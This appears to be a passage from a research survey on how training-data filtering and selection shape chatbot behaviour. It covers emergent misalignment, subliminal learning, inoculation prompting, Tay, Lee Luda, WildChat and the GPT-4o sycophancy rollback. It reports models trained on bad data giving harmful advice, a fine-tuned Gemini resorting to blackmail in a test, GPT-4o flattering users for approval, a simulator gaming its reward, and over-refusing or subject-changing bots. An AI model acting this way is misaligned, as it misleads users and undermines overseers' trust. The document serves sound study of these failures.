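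None of these three studies compared bilevel selection with a plain harm filter that deletes every reply above a threshold. Shi and colleagues could have included this comparison, because they had already scored their conversations for risk. Shen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also used large trusted sets, with as many conversations as the candidate sets. We can therefore learn little from their results about how well the method works with a small trusted set, when a developer would need it most.

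*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of bilevel selection that weights whole sources of training data. Xiao and colleagues instead separate the user's question from the reply, because a low weight for the whole conversation discards both. For the lowest-ranked conversations, they keep the question and have the current model write a new reply. This lowered the loss on safe conversations further, to 0.82. In a dataset of human conversations, this method would also replace some human replies with a model's.

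### Safety examples that still help

Shi and colleagues also varied the share of safety data in the final training mixture. The safety data consisted mostly of rewritten medical answers, and the rest of the mixture came from 50,000 unscreened conversations. Raising the share from 0% to 100% increased Llama's safe replies from 38.0% to 74.7%. Its medical quality score was highest, at 21.3%, when safety data made up half the mixture, compared with 19.9% at a 0% share and 19.8% at 100%. Qwen showed the same pattern.

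Bianchi and colleagues saw serious over-refusal when safety examples made up only 9% of the mixture. The most likely reason for the difference is that their examples were mostly refusals, while Shi and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the doctors' replies useful and avoid excessive refusal. The behavior that safety examples teach may therefore matter more than their number. The comparison is imperfect because Shi and colleagues measured medical quality and did not use an over-refusal test like XSTest.

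### How scoring rules treat cooperative replies

Filters and learned weights both depend on some standard for a good reply. If that standard counts partial help as a refusal, or a clarifying question as an incomplete answer, selection will remove those replies even when they are the most cooperative available. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have published rules that score the same reply differently, but no study here trained models on data selected under different rules and then counted grounding acts.

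Suppose a user asks how to smash a piñata, and the assistant only suggests decorating it. Röttger and colleagues count this as a full refusal in XSTest. On the scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, which runs from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a complete shutdown), a reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative scores 2. A developer who deleted full refusals under the XSTest rule would lose such a reply, but would keep it if they deleted only replies scoring 3 or more.

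XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate or irrelevant. This rule suits a test of refusals but would be a poor way to choose training conversations. A confident answer to the wrong question would pass, and a clarifying question such as "Do you mean the drink?" fits none of the three categories well, because it is neither an attempt to answer nor a refusal.

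Rules based on set phrases are cruder. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures refusal by adding up the probabilities a model gives to a list of phrases. The list includes "No," and "I am not sure that it's", which people also use to disagree and to admit doubt, and "I am really sorry", which could naturally begin a reply to Ana. In one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted replies that began with "No" or "I am sorry" as refusals. If either rule were used to filter training data against over-refusal, it could delete disagreements and acknowledgements along with the refusals.

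Harm scores can also be too high for harmless replies. Bianchi and colleagues trained their harmfulness scorer only on conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot, and it rated helpful replies to ordinary requests as harmful. Adding 2,000 ordinary helpful examples to its training data fixed this. When Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, the models' ratings agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on which replies were harmful. Filtering a training set with one judge could therefore remove replies that filtering with the other would keep.

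Real professional conversations can also score badly under rules written for chatbots. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score about 100,000 replies from the medical website, and it rated only 27.7% relatively safe. Many of the others may contain bad advice, but the safety criteria also cover overconfident diagnosis and unlicensed medical practice, so a doctor's reply might score badly for something a doctor is allowed to do but a chatbot is not.

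Some newer safety training rewards the most helpful reply that stays within safe limits, instead of treating answering and refusing as the only options. This makes partial help more likely to be rewarded. Clarifying questions are still at a disadvantage when a judge scores a single reply, because their benefit appears only after the user answers.

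## Why do some behaviours survive when the examples that show them are removed?

Deleting examples can remove a behaviour when a limited, recognisable group of them causes it. Deletion often fails when many examples each contribute a little, or when the model could already behave that way before fine-tuning. In experiments so far, it has worked fairly well on refusals and bad advice but poorly on an assistant's conversational manner.

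Supervised fine-tuning is a natural place to look for the cause of an unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on safety-related tests. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

### Finding the responsible examples

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. In 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, compared four methods:

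- A language-model judge reads each example and scores it against written rules. Rosser and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash and told it to look for indirect influence too, such as a deferential tone in a reply about something unrelated.
- An activation probe is a simple classifier that works on activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal state. The researchers had a larger Olmo model write replies that strongly showed a behaviour and replies that strongly avoided it, and found the direction that best separated the two groups. An example scores highly if its activations lie far along that direction.
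- The activation-shift method compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The average change on questions that bring out the behaviour gives a direction, and an example scores highly if its own activations changed in a similar direction.
- Influence functions estimate how much a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. EK-FAC is an approximation that makes this calculation affordable for large models.

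The last method has a compact formula, which Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also use:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The two gradients ($\nabla_\theta$) are the rates at which the behaviour and the loss change with the parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves.

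In a model with a single parameter, raising that parameter might increase the behaviour at a rate of 2 and lower the example's loss at a rate of 3, with a curvature of 6. The influence is then $-2 \times (-3)/6 = 1$, so adding 0.01 to the example's weight increases the behaviour by about 0.01. In a real model, $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so computing it exactly is impractical.

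Each method ranks the training examples. To test the ranking, researchers remove the top examples, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after removing the same number at random. The random comparison is necessary because training on less data can itself change a model, as it seems to have done in Shi and colleagues' medical experiment.

### A test with known bad data

Rosser and Lee first tried the methods on data where they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, meaning the model also gives bad answers on other subjects. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o judge 100 answers to each of eight questions.

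| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge did best, but its task was easy because anyone who reads risky financial advice can see what is wrong with it. EK-FAC's small lead over random removal could be chance, since there were only 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also removed more risky examples than the activation-shift method but left about twice as much misalignment, so misalignment depends on more than the number of bad examples removed.

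Paulo and colleagues studied these differences between bad examples directly. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They retrained 12 times for each comparison, so these results are more reliable than those from a single run.

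The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their effect. Rankings from one model also worked less well on another, so a developer can't expect to reuse one list of the worst examples for every model.

Even a small remnant of bad data can be enough to preserve a behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, it became as misaligned as a model trained on all of it. Rosser and Lee's judge missed 163 risky examples, and the model trained on them showed no visible misalignment, but those examples were mixed with 5,837 harmless chats.

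### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to ordinary fine-tuning data. They started with Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of a published Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. To save money, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

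They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other heavy formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

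For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They removed the top 10% of examples according to each method and retrained, then did the same with the top 25%.

Only refusal clearly fell more than it did with random removal. The probe also seemed to work on ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too. In a longer test, Rosser and Lee used the judge to remove more and more both-sides answers. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random removal.

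Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

When Rosser and Lee trained only on unrelated material, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems, every behaviour except refusal still increased, though bold text and validation of feelings increased less. Refusals returned when they combined the coding problems with the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. This is good evidence that those examples cause refusals.

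Rosser and Lee deleted the bold marks from the training data and kept the words, but the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers as before. Bold text should have been the easiest behaviour to remove, because a program can find every instance.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Deleting examples can remove one behaviour but not another, depending on how support for the behaviour is spread across the training data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a behaviour appears in full once it has 500 units of support. If 600 examples contribute one unit each and the rest contribute nothing, finding and deleting those 600 removes the behaviour. If all 25,000 examples contribute a tenth of a unit each, the total is 2,500, and deleting a quarter of them leaves 1,875, still well above 500. Ranking examples by their contribution doesn't help in the second case, because they all contribute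 about equally.

Refusals seem to be learned from a concentrated set of examples, because they appear in reply to a particular kind of request, and coding problems contain few such requests. A tone or format can appear in a reply to almost anything, so a model can learn it from examples across the whole dataset.

Rosser and Lee favour another explanation, that the model already had these habits before fine-tuning. Its mid-training data included text resembling an assistant's replies, including an earlier fine-tuning collection. The model could have learned from this text that heavy formatting, hedging and comforting people all belong to one assistant persona. Training on any assistant's replies, even about code, would then bring out the whole persona.

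Several of their tests support this. The mid-trained model often strayed from the task and gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers started its reply with "Okay," or counted only the usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model on all seven behaviours, and for some the difference disappeared. Filtering was also somewhat more effective when they started from a version without mid-training, especially for validating feelings. With that version, coding problems alone brought out less of the assistant's usual behaviour.

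The persona explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In another test, the researchers cut off a reply just before it would have shown one of the behaviours and had both models continue it. The results suggest that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, even though filtering couldn't remove that habit. Weak support spread over many examples would explain this better. Rosser and Lee mention this possibility and say they would need more experiments to confirm their preferred account.

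Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also provides evidence against the simplest form of the persona explanation. Researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, paired with either replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the replies in Olmo's own training set, which other companies' models had written. With the Gemini replies, the model more often doubted that the year was 2026 and more often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. But its tendency to express distress after repeated criticism depended little on which model had written the replies. If all three traits belonged to one Gemini persona, they should have changed together.

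In the same experiment, replacing replies worked better than deleting prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini replies to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. They interpret this to mean that when a developer deletes examples of a behaviour, the model still learns it from similar behaviour in the remaining examples. A replacement reply shows the model what to do instead, as Tice and colleagues' added stories did.

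### How far the failure extends

Rosser and Lee's assistant gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model, so some changes in its behaviour may have been hard to see. It was also trained on only 1% of the usual data, using an adapter, and filtering might have a different effect with full fine-tuning on all the data.

The bold result is also in doubt. A reader attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and reported that removing bold marks from the right part of the data reduced bold text. Before fine-tuning, the model in the replication already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. Different test questions might explain the gap, and the reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. The claim that removing bold marks has no effect is weak until somebody repeats the experiment with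 shared code.

Critics also pointed out that the findings don't apply to pretraining filters, and the researchers agreed. If a developer removes the source of a habit before any training begins, the model can't have learned that habit in mid-training.

Filtering has also worked on other post-training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how preference optimisation taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the preference examples that a probe flagged, then retraining, significantly reduced this compliance. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is unusually easy to filter.

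Another success involved ordinary conversations. *Concept Influence* (2026) tests attribution methods by ranking examples and retraining, mostly on datasets built to cause misalignment. A summary of the paper also reports results on Open Assistant chats. Training on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38% to 67%, but increased harmful outputs by about 2%. Training on only the "safest" 5% gave the same ability with a substantially lower score for "evil" behaviour. The summary doesn't mention any test of whether the selected chats kept their clarifying questions and disagreements.

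If habits in cooperative talk have diffuse causes, a developer may be unable to remove an evasive both-sides habit by deleting the replies that show it. Deleting some clarifying questions may also do little damage, provided the model had the habit of asking them in the first place and enough other examples support it. Rosser and Lee didn't test clarifying questions.

### When an example teaches more than it shows

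All these methods face a deeper difficulty because an example's visible content doesn't determine what a model learns from it. Emergent misalignment is the best-known case. Betley and others discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained none of these things.

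The surrounding conversation mattered as much as the code. The original tests showed no broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A program that examined only the code would have missed the difference between these datasets.

Even harmless replies can have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model trained on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. These replies contain nothing that a harm filter is meant to remove. The researchers suspect that the odd preferences moved the model away from its usual helpful persona.

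Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to explain a stranger case, subliminal learning, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In the original experiments, Cloud and others (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. No judge could have found the examples responsible by reading them, because they contain nothing about cats.

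Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's rank, which sets its size. In one test, the student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the standing instruction that the student had seen during training. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that hidden signals affect ordinary assistants, although Cloud and others also found it in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

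Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain Google DeepMind's results either. It usually requires a teacher and student that started from the same parameters, and the two Gemini models did not.

These cases also make a clean test result less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat replies. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when asked to format its answers as Python code. Rosser and Lee's judge left 163 risky examples in the data, and they found no misaligned answers when they tested the model on general questions without such cues. Their model might still have misbehaved on questions that closely resembled the risky advice.

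### Changing the context of bad examples

If context affects what a model learns, a developer can keep a bad example and change its context. Inoculation prompting does this by adding, during training, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model is in use. It resembles conditional training, except that the tag is an ordinary instruction and the developer doesn't need a tag marking good text to get good replies.

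Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normal fine-tuning teaches a model both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to the training examples, models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks, or unusual tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers. They still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, similar-looking instructions that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

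The proposed mechanism follows from the training loss. Suppose a model gives a token in a malicious reply a probability of 0.01, which produces a loss of about 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Changing the model's general behaviour would then reduce the loss by less, because the instruction already makes much of the reply more likely.

The method is likely to fail when the model refuses to follow the instruction, because the instruction then can't make the unwanted behaviour less surprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment before training, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests. Asking the model to play a villainous advisor worked better.

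A more serious problem is that the behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction itself could trigger misalignment after training, and so could similar instructions with a harmless or even opposite meaning. Training on the model's own replies reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that an instruction brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal state it produces in the model is closer to the one the original instruction produces. A developer could use this similarity to choose which instructions to test before release.

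Inoculation could in principle separate Ben's swearing from his cooperation. A developer would train on his whole reply under an instruction such as "You swear when you talk to friends", then remove the instruction after training, hoping that the model would keep his objection and his question. Nobody in these studies tried this with conversation. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters, so some of Ben's cooperation might disappear along with the swearing.

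## What happens when models learn from real people's chats?

A model that learns from real people's chats can become abusive, reveal private details or flatter its users. The filters developers use to prevent this can also remove greetings, long collaborations and civil replies to rude remarks.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people it talked to, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*). The paper also cites a comparison in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person. Logs of chats with machines can therefore be rougher than ordinary conversation.

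### Reddit, filtered three ways

Xu and colleagues worked at Facebook on BlenderBot, a chatbot pretrained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit talk. To compare ways of making it safer, they trained smaller models, with 400 million parameters, on three altered versions of the Reddit data:

- Filtering by content removed a reply if a safety classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it.
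- Filtering by author removed everything by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.
- Teaching safe replies kept half of the flagged examples but replaced the human reply with a change of subject, such as an invitation to talk about paddleboarding. The other half was discarded.

The researchers then had each model reply to Reddit threads and ran a classifier on the replies. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on polite chats between crowd workers.

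| Reddit data | Share kept unaltered | Replies flagged after pretraining | Replies flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 15.9% | Not reported |
| Filtered by author | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Filtered by content | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Safe replies added | About 70% | 0.05% | 0.2% to 13.2%, depending on the mixture |

Filtering by author discarded more than twice as much text as filtering by content, yet the model pretrained on the author-filtered text gave nearly twice as many flagged replies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many usually civil people who sometimes write something toxic, because the author filter kept their posts. After fine-tuning, the two filters gave almost the same result.

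Filtering by content also removes harmless replies to flagged messages. It would remove Ana's answer to Ben ("just the launch") because his message contained "Shit", and it would remove a calm objection to an insult. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained without abusive messages may copy a user's abuse or agree with it. DialoGPT, whose developers had filtered its Reddit data, replied "That sounds like fun" when a user said he went to the park to steal people's things.

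To reduce harmful replies, researchers fine-tuned the full-sized BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on safe replies that changed the subject. The share of its replies to Reddit threads that were flagged fell from 10.0% to 0.9%. In conversations that crowd workers had designed to provoke bad replies, human judges accepted 75.6% of the fine-tuned model's replies, compared with 55.0% of the original's. A separate classifier that blocked bad messages during the chat achieved a higher acceptance rate, up to 94.4%.

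But the safer BlenderBot changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies to Reddit threads. In the paper's examples, a similar model answered "Women belong in the home" by suggesting they talk about Piccadilly Circus. This avoids harm but contains no objection, question or acknowledgement. People rated the fine-tuned model about as engaging as the original, but it never changed the subject in the ordinary chats they rated, so the ratings are weak evidence that it conversed well. The test didn't cover a user like Ana, who has had bad news and might swear about it.

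### Lee Luda and private messages

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it had built using private messages. People had shared their chats from the messaging app KakaoTalk with the company so that another Scatter Lab app could analyse their relationships. Luda answered users by choosing from about 100 million messages that young women had written.

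Users found Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda strikingly natural, but it also made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, and some replies appeared to contain real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $90,000). The commission found that people who had accepted a general clause about developing new services had not agreed to let their messages be used in a chatbot. Before relaunching Luda in 2022, Scatter Lab disguised the personal details in its training data, replaced the stored messages with replies written by a model, and added abuse detection.

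A harm filter alone would not have solved the privacy problem, because a kind message between friends can also be private. Conversations like Ana and Ben's are some of the best evidence of how people clear up misunderstandings, but a developer needs permission from both friends to use them.

### Telling helpers from trolls

A chatbot that keeps learning from its users also needs a way to decide whom to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. Simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Helpers label correctly, but in the main test half the users are trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time. In a harder case, the trolls are "gaslight trolls", who send only disguised abuse, without obvious swear words, and always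 mark it safe.

To find bad labels, they trained classifiers on parts of the data and flagged labels in the rest that disagreed with the classifiers' predictions. They then removed flagged examples, users with too many flagged labels, or both. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages, with equal weight for safe and unsafe ones.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
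|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove troll data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users was less effective than removing single examples, because even trolls supply some correct labels. Combining the two worked best against ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, all of these methods did worse than no filtering. This may be partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse to offset the trolls' false labels. The first column also shows that filtering made results slightly worse when every user was honest.

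Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which combines a message's own score with the record of the person who wrote it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other messages})$$

Here $f$ measures how trustworthy the message looks, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same person's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Suppose a classifier gives Ben's reply 0.3 because of the swearing, but his other messages average 0.9. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the reply scores 0.6. The same words from somebody whose other messages average 0.1 would score 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep Ben's reply and remove the other one. The 2020 author filter used a person's record only to delete more, but a record can also help keep a harmless message that a detector has wrongly flagged.

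This method beat scoring messages one at a time on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. However, the standard for a bad message was loose. Crowd workers answered whether each message was "a good response". In the wider BlenderBot 3 data, they had judged 31% of people's messages to be poor quality, but only 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. Others had problems such as being off topic or making no sense. A filter tuned to this standard could treat confused users as trolls, which would give a chatbot fewer chances to learn how people sort out confusion.

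### What researchers remove from WildChat

Most research on real chats with present-day assistants relies on a few public collections, and WildChat is one of the largest. Two recent projects filtered it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve an assistant using its users' reactions. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that plays the user, so that developers can test assistants without recruiting people.

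Both groups removed chats that weren't in English. The table gives their other main rules. The last column is an inference from how each rule works, since neither group measured what natural behaviour its rules removed.

| Rule | Reason for it | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop chats of more than 10 turns (Jin and colleagues) | They tend to lose focus | Long collaborations and late corrections |
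| Drop users with fewer than 3 chats (Jin and colleagues) | Too little history to infer preferences | People who came once with a single problem |
| Drop users with more than 100 chats (Jin and colleagues) | Often automated | People who rely on the assistant every day |
| Drop users who give no meaningful feedback (Jin and colleagues) | Nothing to learn from | People who accept an answer without comment |
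| Drop chats with one user message (Gul and colleagues) | No exchange to imitate | People who were satisfied, or gave up, after one reply |
| Drop chats with an opening message that occurs 50 times or more (Gul and colleagues) | Copied templates | Chats that open with a plain "hi" |
| Drop chats with labels such as "User:" in the first message (Gul and colleagues) | Attempts to get around the chat service's limits | People who paste in a conversation to ask what somebody meant |
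| Drop chats that name certain video-game characters (Gul and colleagues) | Fiction by one prolific user | Other fans' chats, and perhaps chats about real people with those names |

The limit on long chats works against Jin and colleagues' purpose, because long chats are unusually rich in the user reactions that the team wanted. The team used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request and added feedback, such as a correction or an extra condition. After the fifth turn, the share was 83.2%. Cutting off each long chat after the tenth turn would have kept the opening exchanges.

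The rule about game characters shows how hard it is to remove one person's influence by filtering on content. One user had written so much *Doki Doki Literature Club* fiction that Gul and colleagues removed every chat that mentioned any of four characters' names. Two of these, Monika and Yuri, are common first names, so if the program simply searched for them, it would also have dropped a question about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. Filtering by author or capping the number of chats from each person would have been more precise. A cap would also have kept some of the fiction, which is a real use of a chatbot.

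Together, Gul and colleagues' rules cut 3,199,860 chats to 199,249, about 6% of the original number. They started with chats already marked non-toxic, so toxicity explains little of the reduction. Removing chats with a single user message probably explains the largest part, although they don't give separate counts. Removing those chats makes sense for their purpose, but a simulator trained on the rest has no examples of a person who asks one question and leaves.

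Their project also reverses the usual masking, so the model learns to write the user's side of the chat. A conversation passed their naturalness test if at least one of three detectors judged it more likely to be human than artificial. Their trained simulator passed in 71.8% of conversations, compared with only 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it was told to act as a user. This is good evidence that training on users' messages teaches a model to sound like a user. They didn't test whether an assistant trained this way would cooperate better.

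### Learning from what users say next

Jin and colleagues turned users' follow-up messages into training data. When a user replied with feedback, the researchers had a model revise the earlier answer using that feedback. They then used preference optimisation to train the assistant to prefer the revision to the original. They also had a model summarise each person's preferences from past chats, and gave the assistant this summary during training.

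They started with Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out chats. OpenAI's o3 model judged which answer each user would prefer.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Answers revised with the feedback | 52.0% |

The feedback itself accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, and the rest came from training on the same kind of chats without it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of single requests, the feedback added only half a point (35.2% compared with 34.7%). The feedback therefore seems to help mainly in longer chats with real users. In a small study, ten participants preferred the feedback-trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

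Training on the revised answers improved results on the user test by 23.4 points with quality filters, but only 2.5 points without them. Jin and colleagues discarded a revision if a scoring model rated it below the original, partly to avoid learning from harmful feedback. They also instructed the revising model to follow safety guidelines even if the user asked it not to. Chats from 1,268 people improved the model more than a similar amount of data from ten people.

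Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8% across four tests, but in that experiment a program, not real users, wrote the feedback, in messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The main experiment was partly artificial too. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they replaced them with answers from Llama, so some users' complaints may not fit the answers that now come before them.

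The method could also penalise clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks for help with a message to her manager about losing the Atlas project, and the assistant asks, "Were you taken off the whole project, or just the launch?" She answers, "Just the launch." The model that sorts follow-ups is given only her two messages and is told to count added detail as feedback, so it could classify the assistant's question as a failed answer. The revision would be a finished message about the launch, and training would teach the assistant to write that message before it could know that she had lost only the launch.

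One of the quality filters would probably remove this pair by accident. It drops pairs with a short rejected answer because short answers are often a sign of a confused request. The assistant would then learn nothing from the exchange about whether to ask. It could learn that the question was useful only if a sorting step also considered the assistant's turn.

Training on real users' preferences may not make an assistant sound more human, either. From the chat histories of 5,000 WildChat users, a model inferred that 84.5% preferred a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. The users weren't surveyed, and they were often using ChatGPT for work. The result still suggests that training on their preferences could make an assistant sound less like they do when they talk to friends.

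### Training on approval

A simpler way to use people's reactions is to count their ratings. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval at the expense of better answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

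The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had helped limit sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training combines a quality score $q$ with a predicted approval score $a$:

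$$R = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,a$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much approval counts. For example, Ana might tell an assistant that she will resign tomorrow. A reply that objects and asks what happened has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. Another that praises her courage has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reply that objects and asks | Reply that praises |
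|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training favours the praise when the weight is above one third. This happens even if the quality score stays in place and nobody adds flattering examples. A filter for harmful text would flag neither reply.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own mistake and not a controlled experiment. The same update also adjusted the model's default personality, which could have contributed.

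OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news analysis, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had liked it in A/B tests, in which different people get different versions. Those tests also measured what users liked at the time, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please.

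Even sincere approval can be a bad measure of help. Ana rates the reply before she finds out whether resigning was a mistake. She may also lack the knowledge to judge an objection, which is often why the objection would help her. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and the silence of the others is hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues found praise or satisfaction in only 1.25% of the WildChat messages they sorted, and they note that satisfied users often just leave.

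Training also makes a measure less reliable by rewarding whatever raises it. Gul and colleagues saw this when they rewarded their simulator for fooling a fixed detector. Within 75 steps, the simulator had learned to get top scores by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations. They solved this by retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output, but developers can't update their users' reactions to flattery in the same way.

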